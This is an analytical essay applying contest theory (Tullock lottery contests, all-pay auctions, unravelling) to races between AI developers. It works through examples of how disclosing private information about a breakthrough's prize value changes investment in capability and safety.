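# Racing with private information about the value of the prize: what verifiable disclosure does to investment in capability and safety

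## The race, the hidden prize and the meaning of disclosure

In a technology race, several developers invest money, staff and computing power to try to reach the same breakthrough first. How much each invests depends partly on what it expects to gain by winning, which it may know while its rivals can only guess. Economists have studied this kind of private information for decades, mostly in lobbying, patents and procurement. Applied to AI, their work bears on when a developer that knows what the next breakthrough is worth would prove it to its rival, and whether both would then invest more or less in capability and in safety.

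Suppose two AI developers of similar size must both decide now how much to spend. One, the informed developer, has run early versions of its next system and knows from the results roughly what the finished system would earn. The other, the uninformed rival, has no such results and knows only the odds that the breakthrough will be worth a little or a lot.

The prize value is what winning the race is worth to a developer compared with losing it. A breakthrough can be worth an enormous amount to the world and still carry a small prize value if whoever comes second soon earns nearly as much. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list reasons why being first might pay: patents and secrecy, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce hardware and talent. But they also cite arguments that latecomers often do better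 because latecomers can use the front-runner's research and know more about the market. They add that AI development may have no finish line. In that case, the prize is whatever a developer gains from its lead while it lasts.

### The contest and its formula

Economists call a competition a contest when all sides spend resources to win a prize and the losers do not get theirs back. The resources are each side's effort. In the simplest version, the lottery contest (or Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock), a developer that spends x against a rival that spends y has

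chance of winning = x / (x + y).

Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as if every dollar bought one ticket in a draw. A developer that spends 30 against a rival's 20 wins 60 percent of the time. If winning is worth 100 to it, its expected profit is 60 minus 30, or 30. If both sides halved their spending, the odds would stay the same and both would be better off, so even bitter rivals share some interest in spending less.

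A draw of tickets can model research because patent races and innovation tournaments can be strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest, meaning that players face the same incentives in both. *Information Acquisition in Rent-seeking Contests with a Common Value* reports this result, which comes from Baye and Hoppe (2003). The basic contest does not include the possibility of a disaster, so anything about safety has to be added to it.

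The other extreme is the all-pay auction, in which the highest effort always wins and the losers don't recover the effort they spent. An effort of 30 always beats an effort of 29. Contests can fall anywhere between the two extremes, depending on their decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. One common way to model decisiveness is to raise both efforts to a power r, so that a contestant with effort x beats a rival with effort y with probability x^r / (x^r + y^r). With efforts of 30 and 20, the leader wins 60 percent of the time at r = 1, 69 percent at r = 2 and 98 percent at r = 10. As r grows without limit, the formula approaches the all-pay auction's rule.

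Decisiveness affects safety as well as spending. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. No one knows how decisive the AI race is. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, needs a number for how sharply an earlier arrival date raises a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. The paper assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then solves for the sensitivity that would lead them to do so. That is a reasonable way to build a scenario, but it doesn't measure the actual sensitivity.

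Hidden knowledge enters through the idea of a type, one of the possible values that the informed developer may turn out to hold. Denter and Sisak (2010), in *Where Ignorance is Bliss, ’tis Folly to be Wise*, study the case closest to the two developers above, though they describe it as lobbying. Everyone knows what winning is worth to the rival; call that v. The informed side's value is low with probability q and high otherwise. The informed side picks one effort if its value is low (x_L) and another if it is high (x_H). The rival cannot tell which it faces, so it picks a single effort y to maximise

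[q · y/(y + x_L) + (1 − q) · y/(y + x_H)] · v − y.

Under incomplete information, an equilibrium consists of the informed side's efforts x_L and x_H, for a low and a high value of the prize, and the rival's single effort y. Neither side, whatever its type, would want to change its own effort given the other's. If the informed side reveals its value, the rival can choose one effort against a low type and another against a high type. Disclosure changes spending because the rival replaces y with these two efforts and the informed side responds to each.

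### Whose value is hidden?

Suppose the informed developer also owns an office-software business, and its tests show that the new system would fit that product unusually well. The rival has no such business. The hidden value of the prize is then a private value, because it applies only to the informed developer. If the rival learns this value, it learns how much the informed developer wants to win, but nothing about what it would gain by winning itself.

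Now suppose the tests show instead that the next system can carry out long engineering projects unaided, and that customers would pay anybody who sold it. That is a common value, the same for whoever wins. The rival's problem changes, because its own prize now depends on the hidden type:

q · y/(y + x_L) · v_L + (1 − q) · y/(y + x_H) · v_H − y.

Here v_L and v_H are the low and high values of the prize. In this case the rival learns from disclosure both how hard the informed developer is likely to compete and how much the prize is worth to the rival itself. Good news about a private value may persuade a rival to spend less, but if the value is common, the news also gives the rival a reason to spend more.

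Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2010), in *Information sharing in contests*, analyse an all-pay auction between two firms that each hold private information about the value of the prize. If both firms share what they know, expected effort falls when the values are private but rises when the value is common. Most AI discoveries would presumably combine the two, because the market would be large for any firm but a little larger for one with the right customers, so it is hard to apply either result directly.

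### Value, capability, progress and risk

Many models of AI races include private information, but it is usually about something other than the value of the prize. Emery-Xu and his co-authors compare races in which each state's capability is unknown to everyone, known only to that state, or public. *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (2022) likewise examines whether a player gains by revealing its strength to an opponent who is unsure of it.

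Progress is hidden when rivals cannot see how far along a developer already is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose capabilities become visible, and begin to produce profit and danger, only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can react, which makes it more tempting to abandon a slow pace that both had kept.

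Hidden risk is also different from a hidden prize value, because a developer might know that its system is riskier than it looks even when everyone knows what the prize is worth. Askell and colleagues point out that customers cannot inspect a complex machine-learning system for safety, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and so cannot pay less for a dangerous one.

One kind of capability, efficiency at turning money into performance, affects competition in the same way as the private value of winning. Suppose one developer values winning at 50 and gets two units of performance per dollar, while another values winning at 100 and gets one unit per dollar. Written in terms of performance, the first developer's payoff is exactly half the second's. Halving a payoff does not change which choice is best, so the two compete identically. Kovenock and colleagues use the same rescaling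 to extend their results from hidden values to hidden costs of effort. The rescaling fails for a head start, because past progress counts towards winning whatever the developer spends next.

In practice, a single piece of evidence could reveal all four. An internal test that proves the market is large also shows how capable the system is, how close it is to release and perhaps how it misbehaves. It would then be hard to attribute a rival's reaction to the prize value alone. Publishing the method has a larger effect than revealing the prize value, which leaves the contest in place. In Gan's idealised version of open source, every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so no lab can get ahead and the contest disappears.

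### What counts as disclosure

A chief executive who announces that the next system will be worth trillions is engaging in cheap talk, a costless claim that nobody can check. Either a low type or a high type could make the announcement, so on its own it proves little. A costly signal is an action that rivals believe because a different type would lose too much by taking it. Denter, Morgan and Sisak (2022), in *Showing Off or Laying Low?*, study a newcomer that can use a costly signal to show its talent to an incumbent before a contest, and find that only exceptionally talented newcomers do so.

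Under verifiable disclosure, the informed developer can stay silent but cannot lie, because it must prove whatever it discloses. Kovenock and colleagues describe this as "providing hard evidence that fully reveals the realization of one's signal". An AI developer might come close by letting an outside evaluator run the tests and publish the scores, or by showing signed contracts. Revenue forecasts are harder to verify, since an auditor can confirm that a forecast exists but can hardly confirm that it is right or that management believes it. Some components of the prize's value may therefore be impossible to disclose in this strict sense.

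Disclosure is voluntary when the informed side chooses it and mandatory when a rule imposes it. Denter and Sisak contrast American lobbyists, who were legally required to report their spending every quarter, with lobbyists in the European Union, who at the time could choose whether to register. In both cases, a competitor could only infer the value at stake from the reported spending. An agreement under which each firm shares only if the other does falls between voluntary and mandatory disclosure.

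Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. As Gan describes it, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties. A company could comply fully without telling its rivals what it expects to earn.

The effect of a disclosure policy also depends on when the developer chooses it. A developer may commit to a policy before it learns its own value, much as a company might promise to publish all its test results whatever they turn out to be. If it commits to silence then, its rival learns nothing from the silence. A developer that decides after learning its value can publish only when the result suits it, so its rival may infer something from silence. This inference starts the chain of reasoning known as unravelling. The same developer with the same evidence can therefore prefer different policies at different times.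 A legal duty to disclose works like an advance commitment because it applies whatever the developer's value is.

### How safety enters the race

Capability investment means resources that raise the chance of winning, and safety investment means resources that lower the chance of disaster. In the most familiar kind of model, both come from one budget. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so a researcher who works on one is lost to the other. If disclosure makes winning look more attractive, firms take the resources for extra speed from safety, unless they can enlarge their budgets.

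Other models let safety improve with time. Fudenberg and Koh compare the more advanced firm's capability with a safety threshold that rises at a constant rate whatever the firms do, and danger begins when capability passes the threshold. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a two-player race to artificial general intelligence, also assumes a rate of safety learning that the players can't change. Players in these models can't invest in safety, so they can gain more of it only by slowing down. Gan's paper falls between this approach and the shared budget. Customers, capability research and safety research all draw on the same chips, but the safety share stays fixed when the labs choose how fast to race, so their choice changes the danger through the speed of research. In Gan's calibration, a lab that halves its research share extends an 18-month period of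 rapid progress to only about 22 months, because its stock of chips keeps growing.

The remaining possibility is that the winner buys safety after it has won and before it deploys. Suppose the winner can spend 5 on tests that remove a 10 percent chance of losing the whole prize. The tests are worth buying if the prize is worth 100, because they save 10 on average, but not if it is worth 40, because they save only 4. A high hidden value would then make a developer race harder and, if it wins with nobody close behind, take more care before deploying. No published model of an AI race appears to work this out in full. The nearest is in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), where two states race to deploy a technology that endangers both, and either can learn more by waiting to deploy. The paper also varies rivalry, which it calls enmity and defines as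 how much worse a contestant finds its rival's safe victory than its own. Rivalry is part of the prize's value, since a developer that dreads its rival's success loses more by coming second.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

A formal model can show whether disclosure raises or lowers effort under stated assumptions, and which assumption the result depends on, but not which assumptions fit OpenAI or Google. No published model appears to combine a private prize value, verifiable disclosure and a separate choice about safety. Any conclusion about all three therefore has to draw on results from different models, which may not be compatible.

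In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prize and so knows the value that players keep private, which makes it possible to compare their spending with the theory's predictions. In the all-pay contests of *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests*, players spent more on average than the equilibrium prediction, and many choices were very timid or very aggressive. When the prize had a common component, players often spent so much that they could expect to lose money even if they won. Experiments on AI races have so far studied questions other than the effect of a hidden prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players made fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk to themselves was high. Its exploratory analyses also found that a player's position in the race and its opponent's earlier moves shaped unsafe choices.

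Real firms and states face the right stakes, but the researcher cannot see the prize value either. Denter and Sisak cite a count by the campaign group Friends of the Earth Europe, in which 60 percent of the 50 largest European firms voluntarily disclosed their lobbying in 2008 and reported spending more on average in the United States than at home. They say this fits their theory that compulsory transparency can sharpen competition. The difference could also arise because firms have more at stake in Washington, or because they report less fully where the law doesn't require it.

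## Theory: how hidden and disclosed prize values change effort

For the lottery contest, a few lines of algebra show when disclosure changes spending and in which direction. In this analysis, an outside rule determines whether the rival learns the prize's value before both sides spend. The analysis does not cover whether the informed developer would choose to disclose, or how the extra effort affects safety.

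Let v be the value of the prize to the informed developer and x the developer's effort. The rival values the prize at w, which everybody knows, and exerts effort y. To begin with, v is a private value.

### The lottery contest, step by step

Suppose the rival knows v. One more dollar from the informed developer raises its chance of winning, x/(x + y), by y/(x + y)². That increase is worth v·y/(x + y)² to it, so it keeps spending until the gain has fallen to one dollar. At that point (x + y)² = vy, and its best reply to the rival's effort is

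x = √(vy) − y.

The rival does the same sum with its own value and stops where (x + y)² = wx. Both conditions hold together only if vy = wx, which means that the two efforts stand in the same ratio as the two values. Solving for each gives

y = w²v / (w + v)²,  x = v²w / (w + v)²,  x + y = vw / (v + w).

If both developers value winning at 2, each spends 0.5 and the total is 1. Wärneryd (2010) shows in *Informational Aspects of Conflict* that total effort falls as the two values move apart around the same average. With values of 1 and 3 the total is 0.75, and with values of 0.5 and 3.5 it is 0.44. The developer with more at stake spends enough that the other gains less from competing and cuts back.

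Now suppose the rival knows only the odds of each possible v. The informed developer's best reply has the same form as before, because it knows its own value and can work out what the rival will spend. For the rival, which has to pick a single effort, an extra dollar is worth w·x/(x + y)², averaged over the possible values of v. Because the informed developer always ends up where (x + y)² = vy, the fraction x/(x + y)² equals 1/√(vy) − 1/v. Setting the rival's average gain equal to one dollar then gives

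√y = w·E[1/√v] / (1 + w·E[1/v]),

where E stands for the average over the possible values, weighted by their odds. The formula holds as long as even the lowest type of informed developer spends something.

The informed developer's best reply makes total effort equal √(vy) with or without disclosure, so disclosure can change total effort only by changing y.

### An example with two possible values

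Suppose v is 1 or 4 with equal probability. The figures in the table come from putting these values into the formulas above. They illustrate the theory and are not estimates based on real developers.

| Rival's value w | Informed developer's value v | Rival's effort, hidden → disclosed | Informed developer's effort, hidden → disclosed | Total effort, hidden → disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.213 → 0.250 | 0.249 → 0.250 | 0.462 → 0.500 |
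| 1 | 4 | 0.213 → 0.160 | 0.710 → 0.640 | 0.923 → 0.800 |
| 1 | average | 0.213 → 0.205 | 0.479 → 0.445 | 0.692 → 0.650 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.444 → 0.444 | 0.222 → 0.222 | 0.667 → 0.667 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.444 → 0.444 | 0.889 → 0.889 | 1.333 → 1.333 |
| 2 | average | 0.444 → 0.444 | 0.556 → 0.556 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.612 → 0.563 | 0.170 → 0.188 | 0.783 → 0.750 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.612 → 0.735 | 0.953 → 0.980 | 1.565 → 1.714 |
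| 3 | average | 0.612 → 0.649 | 0.561 → 0.584 | 1.174 → 1.232 |

When the rival values winning at 3, disclosure raises expected total effort by about 5 percent. At a value of 2, disclosure doesn't change the expected total, and at 1 it lowers the total by about 6 percent. These averages combine increases and decreases. When the rival's value is 3, for example, proof of a high value raises total effort by almost 10 percent, while proof of a low value lowers it by about 4 percent.

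### Why the square root matters

A rival that knows v spends most against an opponent whose value equals its own. Against a much weaker opponent a small effort nearly guarantees victory, and against a much stronger one even a large effort buys little chance of winning. So as v grows from zero, the rival's effort climbs until v = w and then falls again. On the way down it passes through every level it passed through on the way up. Rewriting the rival's effort as

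y = w² / (v + 2w + w²/v)

shows where the matching levels are, since replacing v by w²/v leaves the expression unchanged. A rival with w = 2 spends 0.444 against an opponent with a value of 1, which is half its own, and also against one with a value of 4, which is double. Learning which of the two it faces is then useless to it.

Disclosure has no effect when the rival's value, w, equals √(v_L·v_H), the geometric mean of the low and high values. Denter and Sisak prove that disclosure raises expected total effort when w is above this mean and lowers it when w is below. Their proof assumes that w lies between the two possible values and that the informed developer spends something whether its value is low or high. The probabilities of the two values don't affect the direction of the change. If a low value were nine times as likely as a high one, disclosure to a rival with w = 3 would still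 raise expected total effort, though only from 0.830 to 0.846.

A rival above the threshold is closer to the high type than to the low type. If it doesn't know which type it faces, it holds back against the high type because its opponent may be the low one, and the high type then spends less too. It also spends more against the low type than it would if it knew, which discourages the low type. Secrecy therefore softens the contest in both cases, and disclosure removes this effect. For a rival well below the threshold, secrecy has the opposite effect. Without knowing the type, the rival spends too much against a high type it has little chance of beating, and the high type spends more in response.

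The threshold is the geometric mean of the two possible values of v, which is below their average whenever they differ. If v is 1 or 16 with even odds, the average is 8.5 but the threshold is only 4. A rival's stake of 8.5 is well above that threshold, so disclosure would raise expected total effort by about a third, from 2.41 to 3.22. AI developers plausibly face this kind of uncertainty, since the next system may be worth a little or an enormous amount. If a rival's own stake is fixed and close to the average of the informed developer's possible values, the lottery model predicts that disclosure makes both sides spend more.

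Wide uncertainty can also push the low type out of the race. Under Denter and Sisak's condition, at even odds both types spend something whenever the high value is less than nine times the low one. With values of 1 and 16, the low type spends nothing once the rival's value, w, exceeds about 10.7. A rival with w = 12 that does not know which type it faces spends 1.19, more than the prize is worth to the low type. Disclosure brings the low type back in and raises expected total effort from 2.78 to 3.89.

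Denter and Sisak also consider less decisive contests, in which each further unit of effort adds less to a contestant's performance. They show that there is always a value of w at which disclosure changes nothing. If both efforts are raised to a power r no greater than 1, that value is still √(v_L·v_H), because the rival's best effort is again the same against a contestant with value v as against one with value w²/v. They find a similar pattern when v is equally likely to take any value in a range.

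### When the rival has a secret too

So far we have assumed that the rival's value is public, which fits a listed company whose business is easy to study better than a secretive laboratory. Wärneryd analyzes a case in which both values are private, and each is independently low or high with equal probability. Expected total effort is then the same whether both developers keep their values secret or both reveal them.

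With possible values of 1 and 4, expected total spending is 1.025 with or without mutual disclosure, but disclosure shifts spending toward even matches. It raises the total from 0.41 to 0.5 when both values are low and from 1.64 to 2 when both are high, but lowers it from 1.025 to 0.8 when one is high and the other low. Wärneryd needs the even odds to solve the equations, so the two averages may not be exactly equal at other odds. Still, a rule that makes both sides reveal their values could have a much smaller effect on average spending than a rule that binds only one of them.

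Earlier work reached more cautious conclusions. *Who Gains from Information Asymmetry?*, by Epstein and Mealem, summarises two 1998 papers by Hurley and Shogren on contests with private values. The first finds that when only one player is informed, the effect on investment depends on how uncertain the other player is. The second finds numerically that, when the contestants' stakes are identical, total effort is higher if both players know both values than if one player does not know the other's value. The square-root rule gives the same result if "identical" means that the rival's known value equals the average of the informed side's possible values. With v equal to 1 or 4 and w = 2.5, disclosure raises total effort from 1.098 to 1.126.

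Epstein and Mealem themselves study hidden ability rather than a hidden prize value. Both players know the prize, and it is worth the same to each. A dollar from the informed player counts as e units of performance, where e is low or high, and a dollar from the rival always counts as one. The rival spends the same against a known low type as against a known high type if e_L·e_H = 1. This is the square-root rule again, because 1 is the rival's own ability. If the product is below 1, the rival spends more against a known high type than against a known low one, and when it doesn't know the type, it spends an amount between the two.

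Hidden ability and hidden value have the same effect on performance, but they lead to different spending. When abilities are public, both players in Epstein and Mealem's model spend the same amount, however unequal their abilities. If the prize is worth 3 to both players and the informed player gets either 1/3 or 4/3 units of performance per dollar, the performances and the odds of winning match those in the w = 3 example above. Expected spending is 1.225 when ability is hidden and 1.297 when it is disclosed, compared with 1.174 and 1.232 for hidden and disclosed value. A regulator who observed only spending could not tell whether ability or value had been disclosed.

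### When the prize is worth the same to both

Suppose instead that the hidden value is common, and call it V. The informed developer's best reply is √(Vy) − y, as before. The rival's gain from an extra dollar is now V·x/(x + y)², and averaging this over the possible values gives a simpler result:

√y = E[√V] / 2.

If V is 1 or 4 with equal probability, E[√V] is 1.5, so the rival spends (1.5/2)², or 0.5625. The informed developer spends 0.1875 if the prize is small and 0.9375 if it is large. Its average effort is also 0.5625, so expected total effort is 1.125.

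The two averages are equal in every two-player lottery contest of this kind. In each state, the informed developer chooses effort x so that V/(x + y)² = 1/y, where y is the rival's effort. Substituting this into the rival's first-order condition gives E[x]/y = 1, so the informed developer's expected effort equals the rival's. Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2013), in *Tullock Contests with Asymmetric Information*, prove this for any finite number of possible values, including cases in which the informed side exerts no effort for the smaller prizes.

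After disclosure, each developer spends a quarter of the prize's known value. Total effort falls from 0.75 under secrecy to 0.5 if the prize is small, and rises from 1.5 to 2 if it is large. Average total effort rises to 1.25 because the increase with a large prize is bigger than the decrease with a small one.

Expected total effort is also 1.25 if neither developer knows V, since each developer's effort is then a quarter of the average value. Effort is therefore lowest when only one developer knows V. Wärneryd (2003) reports this ranking for the lottery contest in *Information in conflicts*. The reduction in expected effort equals half the variance of √V, so it grows with the uncertainty about the prize. Einy and colleagues prove that one-sided knowledge lowers effort when the possible values are close enough together for the informed developer to compete for all of them, but leave the general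 case open. In their example with two possible values, the result holds however far apart the values are.

The informed developer also wins less often than its uninformed rival. In the example, it wins 25 percent of the time when the prize is small and 62.5 percent when it is large, or 43.75 percent overall. Both developers spend the same on average, but the informed one spends less than its rival when the prize is small and more when it is large. This uneven spending lowers its overall chance of winning because each additional dollar adds less to that chance than the one before. The informed developer still earns more, since it loses mostly when the prize is small. A developer's record of wins would therefore be a poor guide to whether it knows something its rivals don't.

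A rare but very valuable prize makes the imbalance much larger. Suppose the prize is worth 100 with probability one quarter and 1 otherwise. The informed developer spends nothing on the small prize and 16 on the large one. The uninformed rival always spends 4 and wins 80 percent of the time, but the prize it wins is usually worth only 1. In this model, disclosure would cut total effort from 4 to 0.5 when the prize is small but raise it from 20 to 50 when the prize is large.

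The informed developer need not know the value exactly. Wärneryd points out that the low and high values can stand for the developer's best estimates after seeing an imperfect signal, such as early test results. *Information in Tullock Contests* (Aiche, Einy and colleagues, 2017) extends the two-player results to much more general kinds of information.

### Mixed values, rising costs and more developers

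The rival's condition extends easily to discoveries that mix private and common value. If its own value w changes with v, its effort under secrecy becomes

√y = E[w/√v] / (1 + E[w/v]).

The formula reduces to the private-value case when w is fixed and to the common-value case when w = v. Suppose again that v is equally likely to be 1 or 4. If the rival's value is fixed at 1.5, disclosure lowers expected total effort from 0.871 to 0.845. If the rival's value is instead 1 when v is 1 and 2 when v is 4, it still averages 1.5, but disclosure raises expected total effort from 0.857 to 0.917. In this example, a modest common element is enough to reverse the effect. The direction can therefore depend on how much the rival's value rises with the informed developer's, which outsiders would find hard to measure.

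All these calculations also assume that each unit of effort costs the same as the last. For AI developers, the next thousand chips or the next hundred researchers may cost more than the previous ones. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2015), in *The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests*, study contests in which both sides receive the same news about a common prize, as they might from a public test that neither had seen. Better information leaves expected effort unchanged when unit costs are constant, but lowers it when costs are quadratic.

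If cost equals the square of effort and V is either 1 or 4, each developer's effort falls from 0.559 to an average of 0.530 when both learn V. Its expected spending stays at 0.3125, because the higher effort when V is 4 is disproportionately expensive. Aiche and colleagues show that expected cost stays the same whenever cost is a power of effort and both sides have the same information. Learning V could therefore reduce the amount of capability research without reducing the money spent on it. These results compare two uninformed developers with two informed ones, so they don't show what happens under rising marginal costs when only one developer knows V at the start.

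Some of the two-player results fail when more developers compete. Einy, Haimanko and colleagues give an example with one ignorant player and two informed ones, in which a common prize is worth 1 or 2. The ignorant player spends 0.309, while each informed player spends 0.336 on average. In another example, one informed player faces seven ignorant ones and wins 13.1 percent of the time, compared with 12.4 percent for each of the others, whereas with two players the informed one wins less often. In both examples, disclosing the value to everyone would still raise total effort, from 0.98 to 1.00 with three players and from 1.28 to 1.31 with eight.

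### When the highest effort always wins

In an all-pay auction the formulas change, because a contestant that spends even slightly less than its rival loses for certain. Suppose two developers each have a private value for the prize, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If both values are secret, a developer with value v spends v²/2 in equilibrium, so the expected total spending is 1/3.

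Once both values are public, both developers must randomise their effort in equilibrium, because a rival who could predict it would either slightly exceed it or stay out. Let a be the higher value and b the lower. The stronger developer chooses its effort uniformly at random between 0 and b, so its effort averages b/2. The weaker one stays out with probability 1 − b/a and otherwise randomises in the same way, so its effort averages b²/(2a). Averaged over all possible pairs of values, total effort is 1/6 + 1/9 = 5/18, a sixth less than when values are hidden.

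Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2026), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, prove that disclosure lowers expected total effort for any number of individual contestants whose private values are drawn from the same distribution, whether or not they can choose to stay out. They credit the original result, for a fixed number of contestants, to Morath and Münster (2008). Part of the reduction comes from weaker contestants who stop trying once they know they are behind. The result holds on average, but disclosure can raise total effort when two contestants' values are close. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, total effort rises from 0.725 to 0.756 under disclosure, while with values of 1 and 0.5 it falls from 0.625 to 0.375.

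Boosey and colleagues also find that the result need not hold for groups whose members can leave the work to one another. Total investment may rise when everyone's values become public, because a group's members can see who among them should make the effort, and it always rises when members learn only the values within their own group. Disclosure within an alliance of developers could therefore have the opposite effect from disclosure between rivals.

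When only one side has private information, the all-pay auction has no single threshold like the one in the lottery contest. Denter and Sisak find that disclosure typically lowers total effort unless the rival's value is close to one of the informed side's possible values. The next table applies their equilibrium to the earlier example, in which v is 1 or 4 with equal probability.

| Rival's value w | Lottery contest, hidden → disclosed | All-pay auction, hidden → disclosed |
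|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.692 → 0.650 | 0.719 → 0.813 |
| 2 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.359 → 1.125 |
| 3 | 1.174 → 1.232 | 1.464 → 1.646 |

With w = 2, disclosure always reveals that one side's value is double the other's, and the weaker side then stays out half the time. With w = 1, there is an even chance that disclosure reveals equal values. In that case the two developers' combined effort equals, on average, the value of the prize, which outweighs the reduction in effort when the values are unequal. Disclosure would thus lower effort in a lottery contest but raise it in an all-pay auction when the rival has little at stake. Predicting the effect of disclosure with such a rival would require knowing how reliably the greater effort wins the race.

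When the prize is worth the same to both developers, disclosing its value raises expected total effort in both the lottery contest and the all-pay auction. If V is 1 or 4 and only one developer knows which, the all-pay formula that Einy, Haimanko and colleagues use gives an expected total effort of 1.75. After disclosure the developers are evenly matched at either value, so their expected total effort equals the prize's value, which averages 2.5. This is an increase of 43 percent, compared with 11 percent from the same disclosure in the lottery contest.

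## Theory: who discloses when the claim can be checked

In the calculations so far, the rival's knowledge was fixed. Now suppose the informed developer has proof of its value, already knows what the proof shows, and can either publish it or say nothing. If it says nothing, the rival has to decide what that silence implies about the value. In many settings, the prospect of that inference is enough to make the developer publish.

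### Unravelling in a sale

In a simple example, a seller's product is equally likely to be worth 1, 2 or 3 to buyers. Only the seller knows the value, and the seller can prove it at no cost. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 2. A seller whose product is worth 3 therefore does better by proving it. Buyers then know that a silent seller's product is worth at most 2, so they offer 1.5, and a seller whose product is worth 2 proves that as well. Only a seller whose product is worth 1 stays silent, so buyers can infer its value. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this result, called unravelling, to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), and gives two of its conditions: disclosure is free, and everyone knows that the seller is informed.

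The prediction also requires that the seller can prove any true claim (*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, 2019) and that buyers can adjust in small steps, so that slightly better news always brings a slightly better offer (*Withholding Verifiable Information*, 2022). A rival that can only choose whether to build one more data centre can't adjust this way, so evidence that made it a little less keen might not change its decision. Buyers must also hold correct beliefs about silence, which matters in experiments such as Sheth's *Disclosure of information under competition* (2019).

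Some people with evidence prefer not to show it. For example, a buyer who proved how much she valued a product would only help the seller charge her that amount. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines such cases and finds that they can end in partial disclosure or none.

### Good news or bad news

A seller wants buyers to think well of the product, whereas the informed developer in a race wants its rival to spend less, and either good or bad news about the value of the prize might achieve that.

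The lottery contest makes this precise. When the informed developer replies as well as it can to a rival's effort y, its expected profit is

(√v − √y)².

This holds whenever a type spends anything. Its profit depends on the rival only through the rival's spending, y, so every type wants y to be low. A rival with value w spends most against an opponent with the same value, so proving its value helps a type whose value is far from w, in either direction, and hurts a type whose value is close to w.

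The table continues the example in which v is 1 or 4 with equal probability. Each cell gives expected profit when the rival doesn't know the value and when it does. In the last row the prize is worth v to both developers.

| Case | Low type | High type | Informed developer, average | Rival, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private value, w = 3 | 0.047 → 0.063 | 1.482 → 1.306 | 0.765 → 0.684 | 1.148 → 1.119 |
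| Private value, w = 1 | 0.290 → 0.250 | 2.367 → 2.560 | 1.328 → 1.405 | 0.133 → 0.145 |
| Common value | 0.0625 → 0.25 | 1.5625 → 1 | 0.8125 → 0.625 | 0.5625 → 0.625 |

Against a strong rival (w = 3), the low type discloses because the rival then sees that less effort is enough. The high type prefers to stay quiet, but when the low type discloses, the rival infers from silence that it faces the high type and spends more. Both developers are worse off on average than if neither type could prove anything. The low type gains about 0.015 and the high type loses 0.176, but the low type ignores the high type's loss because it already knows its own type when it decides whether to disclose.

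Against a weak rival (w = 1), the high type discloses and the rival partly gives up. The low type's silence reveals its type, and it then faces a slightly harder contest, but both developers gain on average.

When the prize has a common value, a developer that knows it is small discloses this, and both developers race less hard. The rival therefore infers from silence that the prize is large. The informed developer loses the advantage of knowing more, and the rival gains.

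That loss can be severe when a discovery is rarely valuable. If a common prize is worth 100 with probability one quarter and 1 otherwise, the informed developer earns 16 on average under secrecy and its rival earns 1.75. A developer that finds the prize is worth only 1 would earn nothing by staying silent, because its rival's effort is too high for competing to be worthwhile, but it earns 0.25 by proving the prize's value. The rival can then infer from silence that the prize is worth 100, and each developer's average profit becomes 6.44. The chance to gain 0.25 by disclosing a low-value prize therefore reduces the informed developer's expected profit by about 60%.

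### Several types and the order of disclosure

With more than two possible values, both the highest and the lowest types can gain by disclosing. Suppose the developer's value v is 1, 4 or 25 with equal odds, and the rival's value w is 3. If every type stays silent, the rival spends 0.551. It would spend 0.287 against a known 25, so the highest type discloses. It would spend 0.563 against a known 1, so the lowest type initially prefers silence. But once 25 is ruled out, the rival spends 0.612 against a silent developer, and the lowest type gains by disclosing too. Only the type worth 4 stays silent, and the rival spends 0.735 against it, more than against either other type, because its value is closest to the rival's own.

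The chain doesn't depend on these numbers. Write y(v) for the rival's effort against a known value v. The formula for a rival that does not know the value can be rearranged as

√y = E[(1 + w/v)·√y(v)] / E[1 + w/v],

which is a weighted average of the square roots of its efforts against each silent type. Unless all the silent types would provoke the same effort, at least one of them provokes less than the average and gains by proving its value. Two types can remain silent together only if the rival would treat them identically, and then it makes no difference that it can't tell them apart. The calculation assumes that every silent type spends something.

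### The theorem of Ewerhart and Lareida

Ewerhart and Lareida (2024), in *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, prove a much more general version. They study contests in which luck plays some part and both sides may have private information about their value for the prize, cost of effort or ability. Each contestant learns its own type, decides whether to prove it, and then chooses its effort. If the contest is "uniformly asymmetric", every equilibrium reveals both contestants' types.

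*Voluntary disclosure in unfair contests* (Ewerhart and Grünseis, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, explains what kind of imbalance this requires. As long as both sides compete, the same side, the favourite, must always be more likely to win than the other, the underdog, whatever their types and whatever either discloses.

The proof uses how each developer responds to the other's effort. In the lottery contest, a developer's best reply to a rival's effort y is √(vy) − y, which rises with y while the developer is more likely than not to win and falls after that. So when the rival works harder, a favourite increases its effort and an underdog reduces it.

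The weakest type of underdog that is still silent gains by proving how little it intends to spend, because the favourite can then ease off. The strongest type of favourite that is still silent gains by proving its strength, because this discourages the underdog. Once these two types have disclosed, the same reasoning applies to the next weakest underdog and the next strongest favourite. The process stops when silence can come only from the strongest underdog or the weakest favourite, so that staying silent also reveals a player's type.

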